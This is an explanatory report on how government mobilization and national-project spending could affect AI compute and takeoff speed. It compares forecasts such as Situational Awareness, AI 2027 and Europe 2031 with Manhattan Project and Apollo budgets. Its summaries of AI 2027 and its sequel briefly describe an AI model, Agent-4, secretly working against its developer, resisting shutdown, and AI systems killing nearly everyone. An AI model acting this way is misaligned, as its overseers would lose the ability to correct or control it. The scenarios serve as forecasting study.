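# State Mobilization and National-Project Spending in AI Takeoff Scenarios

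## How spending becomes AI capability

State mobilization is a government's large-scale redirection of money, industry or legal powers toward one goal. The usual American examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which put people on the Moon. Some forecasts of rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) include a similar effort, with a government funding, directing or taking over the leading AI companies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). How much such a program would speed up AI depends largely on how much additional computing power it could put to use, and how soon.

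### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model for users. Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations its chips perform. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 3, the largest run known in mid-2025, took about 4×10²⁶.

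Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing performance. The research group Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI, by the H100's rate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts each of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The peak rates come from specification sheets, and chips run well below them in actual workloads.

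Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this because it is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 software doing the work of ten with 2020 software.

Because the components multiply, their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5 times a year, and chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplied together, those two rates give 5.2, which accounts for more or less the whole increase. For algorithms, *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses an Epoch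 estimate of 3 times a year. Effective compute in the largest runs therefore grows about fifteenfold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. At that pace, a program that multiplied a developer's compute by ten would put the developer about ten months ahead of the trend, and one that doubled it would put the developer about three months ahead.

The step from compute to capability is less certain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares OpenAI's research and development compute from 2018 to 2025 with the length of the tasks its models could complete. Both grew roughly exponentially, and the paper models growth in task length as proportional to growth in compute. However, other explanations would fit seven years of steady growth in both about as well, and converting OpenAI's spending into FLOP involves guesswork about chips and prices.

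### An accounting identity for training compute

One multiplication connects the size of an economy to the size of a training run:

**Training compute = GDP × share of GDP spent on AI × share of that spending on hardware × chip performance per dollar × compute share × running time × utilization**

It generalizes a calculation that Berg and Ho made for a US project with all its chips under one organization. Figures from 2025 and 2026 illustrate each factor.

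Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect combined capital expenditures of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about 2.2% of US GDP, which ran at an annual rate of $33.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a copy of the official series. The total only roughly approximates AI spending, since it includes some of Amazon's ordinary business and sites abroad, and omits every other buyer. It is still well above the 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP that Berg and Ho give for the Manhattan Project and Apollo at their peaks.

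Part of the money goes to buildings, cooling and power equipment. Google put about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter into servers and networking. Epoch AI estimates a similar share for a typical large data center, where hardware makes up about $30 billion of the $44 billion cost per gigawatt of server power. Berg and Ho assume a hardware share of 80%.

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4×10¹² bit-operations per second, or 1.75×10¹¹ operations per second at 8-bit precision. This estimate counts only the price of the chip, about $26,000 for an H100. Berg and Ho's calculation implies about $45,000 per H100, which probably includes the server and network around it. Scaling Epoch's estimate down by the ratio of these two prices gives about 10¹¹ 8-bit operations per second for each dollar of hardware.

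Compute share is the fraction of the world's AI compute that one company or project can use. OpenAI had 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied AI developers together probably had less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The example below assumes that OpenAI gets a similar share of the new chips, 12%. Running time is the length of the training run, and utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Berg and Ho assume a running time of 100 days and a utilization of 0.4.

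| Factor | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP | $33.0 trillion | $33.0 trillion |
| Share of GDP spent on AI | 2.2% | $730 billion |
| Share of spending on hardware | 65% | $475 billion |
| Chip performance per dollar | 10¹¹ FLOP per second | 4.7×10²² FLOP per second |
| Compute share | 12% | 5.7×10²¹ FLOP per second |
| Running time | 100 days | 4.9×10²⁸ FLOP |
| Utilization | 0.4 | 2×10²⁸ FLOP |

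The result is about a thousand times the compute of GPT-4. An estimate based on chip counts is similar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. At the same utilization, that fleet could perform about 1.2×10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

No company puts all its compute into one training run, though. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Most research and development compute goes to experiments. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used research compute worth more than ten times the final training runs of the models they released in 2025. For OpenAI, this leaves at most about a twentieth of its compute for final runs. The identity is best read as an upper limit on what one run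 could use. It also covers only one year of purchases. Chips last for several years, so Berg and Ho add up three years of buying, with each dollar buying 30% more compute than it did the year before.

### What a government can change

A legislature can raise the share of GDP that goes to AI within a budget cycle. Only the net increase in spending matters, because public money that merely replaces private orders adds no chips. Private spending is also rising quickly without government help. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts four tech giants' combined 2026 spending at nearly three times its 2024 level.

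Governments can also change the compute share through mergers, contracts or orders to the owners of data centers. They also influence the delay between payment and use, which the identity leaves out, through permits, land and grid connections. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and the money yields no FLOP until the center has power and chips. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give government orders priority and allocate materials for national defense. Berg and Ho propose using it to move an AI project's power equipment to the front of the queue.

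Chip performance per dollar is much harder to improve in the short run. The 49% annual improvement is an average of uneven gains. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced older chips. A government that wants better chips next year has to use designs already headed for production, though it might get them at a lower price. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch AI's data, partly because Google pays close to production cost while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Forcing prices down would save public money but wouldn't immediately increase the world's supply of chips. A sudden rush of orders could also push prices up. The cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 as supply tightened.

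The remaining factors can add little to training compute. GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is negligible beside a fivefold annual rise in training compute. Utilization depends on engineering. A project could double its FLOP by training for 200 days instead of 100, but at recent rates the effective compute of the largest runs elsewhere would also double during the extra 100 days.

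### What "national project" can mean

A national project is an AI development effort that a government initiates and directs, whether or not it owns the companies. Berg and Ho use a narrower definition, in which the US government starts the project, the project pools private AI resources, and spending reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. This definition suits their estimate of how large a training run could get, but it combines several measures that a government could take separately, with different effects on compute.

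Public money for new compute raises the spending share. It is the only one of these measures that adds to the world's stock of chips, and it does so after a delay.

A government that takes legal control of existing compute can redirect it quickly and on a large scale. If it ordered OpenAI to stop serving customers, for instance, the compute available for OpenAI's research would roughly double without new chips, but the company would lose the revenue that pays for future ones. Such an order might have to reach well beyond the AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

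Consolidation means putting the compute, staff or knowledge of several AI companies under one project. It raises the project's share of the world's compute without changing the total. Merging the five leading developers would give the combined project somewhat less than half, compared with around an eighth for OpenAI alone. Consolidation does not require a government. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to its rival xAI. Conversely, a government could direct each company's work while keeping the companies separate.

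### Takeoff speed, and three ways spending can rise

Davidson measures takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of human cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organizations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. He concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5% might reflect one isolated success, such as self-driving cars, while at 50% the economy would already look very different.

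Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines takeoff as the period between human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguish how fast AI improves from how fast its effects spread through the world.

Takeoff speed depends on the time between Davidson's two milestones, not on when they occur. If both come two years sooner, advanced AI arrives earlier but takeoff is no faster. The length of takeoff is roughly the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute between the milestones, divided by the average number gained per year. Davidson's best guess is that four orders of magnitude separate the milestones, with anything from one to eight plausible.

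Additional spending can affect this interval through a one-time increase in the level of spending, faster spending growth, or a higher spending ceiling, which is the largest share of GDP that AI spending can reach in a takeoff model. Suppose that the gap is four orders of magnitude, that better algorithms and chips contribute half an order of magnitude a year, and that growing spending contributes another half until it reaches its ceiling. The table gives the length of takeoff in years, first with a ceiling too high to limit spending and then with one at ten times the initial level of spending.

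| Change at the 20% milestone | Distant ceiling | Ceiling at ten times initial spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 |
| Spending jumps tenfold at once | 3 | 6 |
| Spending grows twice as fast | 2.7 | 6 |
| Ceiling rises tenfold | 4 | 4 |

With a distant ceiling, the jump and the faster growth both shorten takeoff. With the near ceiling, neither does, because spending reaches the same limit sooner and then stays there while algorithms and chips improve. In that case, only a higher ceiling shortens takeoff. If spending jumps to the near ceiling before AI passes the 20% milestone, AI reaches that milestone earlier but full automation no earlier, so takeoff lengthens to eight years. The example illustrates the distinction but is not a forecast, because it leaves out any effect of AI on AI research and assumes that extra compute does not itself produce better algorithms.

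Davidson writes in his slides that spending may accelerate if certain actors "wake up" to AI's economic and strategic implications, and slow once it reaches limits on budgets or chips. It is hard to tell where the limit on private spending lies in 2026. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Yet the companies are signaling that they will invest even more, and he thinks their combined investment will likely reach a trillion dollars in 2027. A government could raise the limit by borrowing or taxing to fund more than investors will, but not by paying for data centers the companies were about to build anyway.

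A project's share of world compute is also limited, since it cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of world compute and quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require AI investment, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year.

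## What the scenarios say governments will do

Governments intervene in all of the best-known narrative forecasts of rapid AI progress, but in most of them companies and investors pay for the chips. Governments mainly provide security, contracts and legal force.

### The trillion-dollar cluster and The Project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund alongside the essays for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. He therefore had a financial stake in the boom he predicted.

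His chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* starts with the cluster, or group of connected chips, that trained GPT-4. It then extends a trend in which the largest cluster grows tenfold every two years.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
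| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

These rough calculations assume a kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent and chip performance per dollar that improves about 35% a year. The costs are for building a cluster, since nobody can rent one of the world's largest for just a few months. The 2030 cluster would use more than 20% of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment worldwide to grow more slowly than the largest clusters, doubling every year from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

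In his account, companies pay for this build-out, and each round of spending earns enough revenue to justify the next. Investment still runs ahead of revenue because clusters take a long time to build and put to use. He thought one of the big technology companies might reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue around mid-2026. Microsoft, for example, could do it if a third of the 350 million people who pay for Office spent another $100 a month on an AI add-on. After that, he expected companies to invest hundreds of billions of dollars each, some of it borrowed.

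Spending has exceeded Aschenbrenner's forecast of $500 billion worldwide. Fitzgerald puts 2026 spending by just four American companies at $720–740 billion, though some of that isn't for AI.

At this stage, he mainly wants permits from the government. He argues that American natural gas could power even the 100-gigawatt cluster, with about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants, if regulators and the companies' own climate commitments did not prevent it. Companies have since moved toward gas power. Meta ordered ten gas plants for its planned Hyperion data center in Louisiana, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how the forecasts have turned out.

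The government takes a larger role in a later chapter, *IV. The Project*. Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no startup can handle superintelligence. *AGI as National Security*, an anonymous set of notes on the series, compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In the scenario, the AI companies merge into the national effort more or less voluntarily, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars.

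Those trillions might come too late to affect when AGI arrives. Aschenbrenner thinks a cluster costing $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI, and companies would have one by about 2028 if spending follows his trend. The trillion-dollar cluster might then train and run superintelligence, or produce AGI if that proves harder than he expects. He suggests that building it may take "a national consortium", but he projects it from a trend in private spending.

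Aschenbrenner presents The Project as a prediction of what will happen "whether we like it or not". *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to his series, finds it plausible that the investment will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but disputes that a government takeover follows. The objection is fair, because a government that badly wants a technology can also buy it from companies, and Aschenbrenner's own project seems closer to defense contracting than to public ownership.

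The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission similarly urged Congress in 2024 to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). The executive branch would get the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give the AI industry's supplies its highest priority rating. The Commission did not say how much this should cost. Its proposal leaves the companies in private hands, whereas *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* considers the extreme case of a single project under the government's direct control.

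### From customer to overseer

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four coauthors published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI surpasses people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its main Chinese rival is DeepCent. The authors drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They consider their forecast much better grounded through the end of 2026 than after it, and nearly all of the US government's actions in the story take place after 2026.

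China moves first. In mid-2026 its leader, worried about falling behind, begins to nationalize AI research. Chinese AI companies start by sharing ideas, and over the next year their best researchers merge into a group led by DeepCent. The government also creates a Centralized Development Zone at Tianwan, the largest nuclear power plant in the world, with an enormous data center and secure housing for researchers. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go there at first, and close to 100% by August 2027.

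The zone soon has enough power for the world's largest cluster, but it needs at least another year to get the chips, because export controls keep China short of them. By August 2027 it holds the equivalent of 5 million H100s. Nationalization lets DeepCent use more of the country's chips, but China's share of world compute still slips from 12% to 10% over the same period.

In AI 2027, the US government begins as a customer. The Department of Defense hires OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, using a flexible type of contract that avoids most procurement rules. The authors are "not at all confident" that a collaboration would take this form, and chose it mainly to be specific.

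In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, a model only slightly worse at hacking than the best human experts. Someone raises the possibility of nationalizing the company, and a staffer drafts a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalization. The president defers to advisers from the technology industry, who warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. Chinese spies still manage to steal Agent-2. The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

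Government control then tightens. In May, the contract gives everyone who works on OpenBrain's models two months to obtain a security clearance. In July, the trailing American companies push for regulations to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain has the president's support.

By August, AI systems are doing most of the AI research, and the White House restricts chip exports further and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. It also makes plans in case China threatens the American lead. One is to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The White House also has the Pentagon plan attacks on Chinese data centers as a last resort.

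In October a whistleblower leaks a memo with evidence that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The government expands its contract again to set up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives. The government also considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO, but backs off after employees protest. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

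### What happens to the August plan

In AI 2027's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the president never carries out the plan to transfer the data centers. OpenBrain doesn't need the transfer because DeepCent falls from two months behind to three. The president also rejects China's offer of a treaty to pause AI development. In 2028 both countries create special economic zones for robot factories, where the governments waive regulations and "Wall Street invests trillions of dollars". The AI systems later kill almost everyone.

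In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and spends October training a less capable model whose reasoning people can follow, while DeepCent catches up. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the top five trailing US companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. AI 2027 calls this "a form of soft nationalization".

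Unlike the August plan, the November deal has the companies' consent. Their leaders accept token payments and don't sue. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new structure that divides power between executives and officials. The authors think a takeover would cause huge political and legal problems if the CEOs resisted, so the scenario depends on rival executives agreeing to give up most of their compute within weeks.

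In AI 2027, the transfer of compute to OpenBrain happens only in the slowdown ending, and is meant to protect the company's lead after it used some of that lead to work on safety. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, even though OpenBrain has far more compute in the slowdown ending. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consolidation, because OpenBrain also goes back to a weaker type of model. Still, AI 2027 gives no example of a government takeover making takeoff faster than it would have been under private control.

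### Where the money comes from

OpenBrain can pay for its own compute. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario by one of its coauthors, projects that the leading company's revenue will rise from $14 billion in 2025 to $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. Its compute costs rise from $16 billion to $40 billion and then $100 billion over the same years, so revenue covers them from 2026 on. The main text of AI 2027 puts 2026 revenue at only $35 billion, which would leave investors to cover at least $5 billion.

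Much of the hardware belongs to larger technology companies that rent it out. Dean expects spending on AI data centers worldwide to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, driven by demand from AI developers with growing revenues. The four companies' actual investment in 2026 already exceeds his worldwide forecast for the year, as it does Aschenbrenner's.

Public money plays a small part in the scenario. The Department of Defense pays OpenBrain, but the scenario doesn't give the contract's value. The government also funds job training and unemployment insurance, and in the slowdown ending Congress sends payments to workers who have lost their jobs. None of this money goes to chips. The robot factories of 2028 don't depend on public money either. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then, and a fraction of a percent of its shares is enough to buy the car factories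 it wants to convert. The scenario gives no budget for the Chinese effort, though the state clearly directs it.

A takeoff as fast as the story's also leaves little time for public investment to work, so a government would have to rely almost entirely on existing compute. Only nine months pass between the president's decision not to nationalize and the forced sale, while a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Even if Congress had approved hundreds of billions of dollars in February 2027, few of the new data centers would have opened before superintelligence arrived in either ending. The government could have outbid other buyers for chips already in production, but that would mostly have changed who received them.

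### Later revisions

At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back by a year and a half their median forecast for an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best human engineer, but they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

The AI Futures Project's second scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026), keeps the original timeline but gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that start 2027 only a month behind. It also assumes that the government responds somewhat more competently and that Agent-4 doesn't accept being shut down.

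The White House now puts security staff in all three companies. After a NeuroMorph model causes four deaths in a hospital, Congress orders the companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for testing. It also approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI, rather than for a larger AI project. That is 0.15% of what Dean expects the world to spend on AI data centers in 2027.

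In October NeuroMorph and Elaris merge without a government order. The president then has OpenBrain shut down Agent-4 after tests find that it is probably misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of its builders. By November China has taken the lead, and the president decides to consolidate American compute in one company. He chooses Elaris because its model looks more trustworthy, and uses the Defense Production Act to sell Elaris most of OpenBrain's compute.

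In the original story, the government gives the leading company its rivals' compute, while in the new one it gives the leader's compute to a rival. When several companies are closely matched, officials who consolidate compute have to choose which company gets it, and they may choose for reasons other than speed.

The AI Futures Project thinks that many of the scenario's dynamics would be similar if takeoff happened in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on takeoff's speed than on its date. That seems right for the politics of a crisis but less convincing for spending, since a government that started spending in 2027 would have time to build data centers before a takeoff in 2030.

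The organization's policy proposal is further still from a Manhattan Project. Plan A, which it released in July 2026, would have the United States and China regulate AI jointly, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on AI 2027 coauthor Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The plan aims to spread the development of superintelligence over many years instead of one. Coauthor Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it would be "maybe a decade or so". Plan A is a recommendation and not a forecast like the scenarios, but it is relevant here because a government strong enough to take over AI development could also slow it down.

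### A European mobilization

Europe 2031 is a scenario about Europe's position in AI. In its main story, governments keep their current level of ambition, and Europe has slightly more than 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031, about the same as in 2026. In a short epilogue, Europe changes course and triples its share to 15%.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that the world will have about 370 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031 in both the main story and the epilogue. It assumes slower growth than the AI Futures Project projected in 2025, mainly because the machines that print the most advanced chips are in short supply. Europe would have about 21 gigawatts in the main story and 56 in the epilogue. Governments would help by making sites and grid connections available, and would use Europe's place in the chip supply chain to obtain more American chips. Because large data centers take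 years to build, most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031 even if Europe decided to build it in 2026.

The forecast doesn't include a budget for the additional 35 gigawatts, which would cost roughly $1.5 trillion at Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt. Governments wouldn't have to pay for all of it, since the strategy includes attracting investment from American AI companies.

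Europe 2031 assumes that chip suppliers are already working close to their limit, so Europe's gain in compute adds nothing to the world total. Most of the gain comes from the United States, whose share falls by about nine percentage points. If chip supply is that limited, even a program that pays for new data centers mainly redistributes compute, at least until chip production can expand.

The table below compares the scenarios. Shares are percentages of 2026 US GDP ($33.0 trillion), although the spending figures for the two private build-outs are worldwide.

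| Scenario | Who pays | Who controls | Annual spending | Share of US GDP | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, private build-out | Companies, from revenue and borrowing | Companies | $500 billion, rising to $8 trillion | 1.5%, rising to 24% | 2026 to 2030 |
| Situational Awareness, The Project | Congress and companies | Government, with companies as partners | Trillions in total, no annual figure | None given | 2027 or 2028 |
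| US-China Commission | Congress | Government, through contracts | None given | None given | Recommended November 2024 |
| AI 2027, China | Not specified | Chinese government, through DeepCent | None given | None given | From mid-2026 |
| AI 2027, United States | Companies and investors | OpenBrain, with a joint committee from October 2027 | $600 billion, rising to $1 trillion | 1.8%, rising to 3% | 2026 to 2027 |
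| AI 2027, slowdown ending | OpenBrain, through token payments | Committee of executives and officials | None given | None given | November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, close rivals | Companies, plus Congress for safety research | Elaris, with a joint committee | $1.5 billion of public money, once | 0.005% | Mid-2027 to November 2027 |
| Europe 2031, epilogue | Companies and governments, split not specified | Not specified | None given, roughly $1.5 trillion in total | None given | Decision in 2026, most capacity in 2030 or 2031 |

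## Wartime and megaproject spending as a share of GDP

Most of these scenarios give no budget for a government AI effort, so estimates of its possible size usually start from past programs. The usual measure is peak-year share of GDP, a program's spending in its costliest year divided by GDP that year. In the United States, this share ranges from 0.4% for the Manhattan Project to nearly 40% for the military in the Second World War.

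### Historical peaks

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), the main official comparison, puts the two projects at 0.4% of GDP each in their peak years. It was written when some members of Congress wanted an energy program on the same scale. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, about fifteen times the original estimate. Apollo cost $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973. Once Congress had decided to pay for a Moon landing, Apollo's funding rose from $1 million in 1961 to $160 million in 1962 and $617 million in 1963, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the program's spacecraft. Funding peaked at $3.0 billion in 1966, three years before the first landing.

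*Just how much are we spending on AI?*, an investor's blog post, puts Second World War spending at 37.8% of GDP in 1944, close to the figure in official budget tables. The post also gives 12.3% for the First World War in 1918 and 7.7% for the New Deal in 1936.

Private investors have also paid for some very large programs. Railroad investment reached 6.0% of GDP in 1870, according to the same post, and telecommunications investment reached 1.2% in 2000. The spending figures in the table below are approximate, except for Apollo's. The last column multiplies each share by 2026 US GDP of $33.0 trillion.

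| Program | Years | Peak year | Spending that year | Share of GDP | Same share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | 1945 | $0.9 billion | 0.4% | $130 billion |
| Apollo program only | 1960–1973 | 1966 | $3.0 billion | 0.4% | $130 billion |
| All of NASA | Continuing | 1966 | $6 billion | 0.8% | $260 billion |
| Telecom and fiber | 1996–2003 | 2000 | $120 billion | 1.2% | $400 billion |
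| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 1870 | $0.5 billion | 6.0% | $2.0 trillion |
| Second World War | 1941–1945 | 1944 | $80 billion | 37.8% | $12.5 trillion |

### Why published figures differ

Published figures for Apollo spending are either 0.4% or 0.8% of GDP. The lower figure counts only the Apollo program, while the 0.8% that Berg and Ho use counts all of NASA. Sources also differ on NASA's total for 1966. The Congressional Research Service puts it at $4.5 billion, or 0.6% of GDP, while CBS News' *Apollo 11* reports that NASA took about 4.4% of the federal budget, which works out to about $6 billion, or 0.8% of GDP. The $4.5 billion is probably money approved for research and development, and the $6 billion everything NASA paid out.

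Apollo's 0.4% of GDP is the closer comparison for a program with a single goal. The choice between Apollo's share and NASA's matters even more in other years, such as 1963, when Apollo received only a sixth of NASA's funding.

At their peaks, Apollo and the Manhattan Project took the same share of GDP, but Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending and the Manhattan Project took 1.0%. Apollo's budget share was more than twice as large because the federal budget was a much bigger part of the economy during the war. Dividing each program's share of GDP by its share of the budget puts federal spending at roughly 40% of GDP in the Manhattan Project's peak year and 18% in Apollo's. The Congressional Research Service dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, but federal spending was already falling fast by then, so 40% fits 1945 better. The investor's post also gives 1945.

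Cumulative costs are larger still, and people often compare them with a single year of AI spending. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the whole lunar effort at $28 billion, based on original budget documents. That is well above $19.4 billion, partly because it includes Project Gemini, an earlier crewed program. Casey Dreier, who compiled the data, calculates that spending the same share of the economy in 2020 would have taken $717 billion. Four technology companies plan to spend almost exactly that amount in 2026 alone, but Dreier's total covers more than a decade and would be about $1.1 trillion at 2026 GDP.

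Dreier's inflation-adjusted total is much lower, at $326 billion, because the economy has grown far faster than prices. The difference is greatest for the Second World War. The investor's post gives 1944 spending as $1.15 trillion in 2025 dollars, so the four companies' 2026 spending is already more than 60% of the wartime peak in real terms, but about 6% of the peak when both are measured as shares of GDP. The share of GDP is what matters for a mobilization because it indicates how much of everything else the country gave up, while inflation-adjusted dollars indicate roughly how many goods a program bought.

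For private booms, the share of GDP depends on whether the figure is a peak or an average, and on what counts as investment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts railroads at 2.4% of GDP on average from 1865 to 1890, less than half of the 1870 peak, and gives averages of 1.6% for interstate highways and 0.8% for telecommunications. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026), a presentation by the investment firm Apollo Global Management, gives 1.1% for both highways and telecommunications over the same periods, although it lists Van Nieuwerburgh's paper among its sources. A difference of half a percentage point between these booms is therefore weak evidence that one was larger.

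### Private AI investment in 2026

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, June 2026), estimated that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. The plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone now come to 2.2%, so the estimate is already out of date. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. That is an annual rate of about $840 billion, or 2.5% of GDP.

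These totals include data centers in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* counts only investment within the United States, which it puts at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. It adds up data center construction, networking equipment and any spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. It assumes that about 70% of the networking equipment is in the United States, in line with where the large cloud companies invest. Applying that share to the broader total of 2.2% gives 1.5%, so geography could account for most of the gap between the two measures. The narrower measure is better for judging the strain on the American economy, and the broader one for judging how much compute American companies can buy.

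Even the narrower measure is above the Manhattan and Apollo peaks. The broader one is more than five times the Manhattan Project's share and nearly three times NASA's. It also exceeds the peak in total federal research and development spending, which was nearly 2% of GDP in 1964 according to a passage quoted in Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline*.

A new program the size of the Manhattan Project would therefore add fairly little. If none of it replaced private spending, an extra 0.4% of GDP would raise the total from 2.2% to 2.6%, an increase of 18%, or less than a tenth of an order of magnitude. A program the size of NASA in 1966 would add 36%. The comparison with the Manhattan Project made more sense in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for such a program. The four companies spent about $250 billion that year, or 0.85% of GDP, so an extra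 0.4% of GDP would have increased spending by nearly half.

Private investment may rise much further without any government program. In the September draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the projected American buildout would cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or an average of 3.6% of GDP a year; he had estimated 2.8% in the March draft. Both averages exceed his average for the railroads, but neither matches the railroads' peak year. The projection depends on 183 gigawatts of data centers opening by 2032, and developers may well cancel or delay some.

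### The remaining headroom

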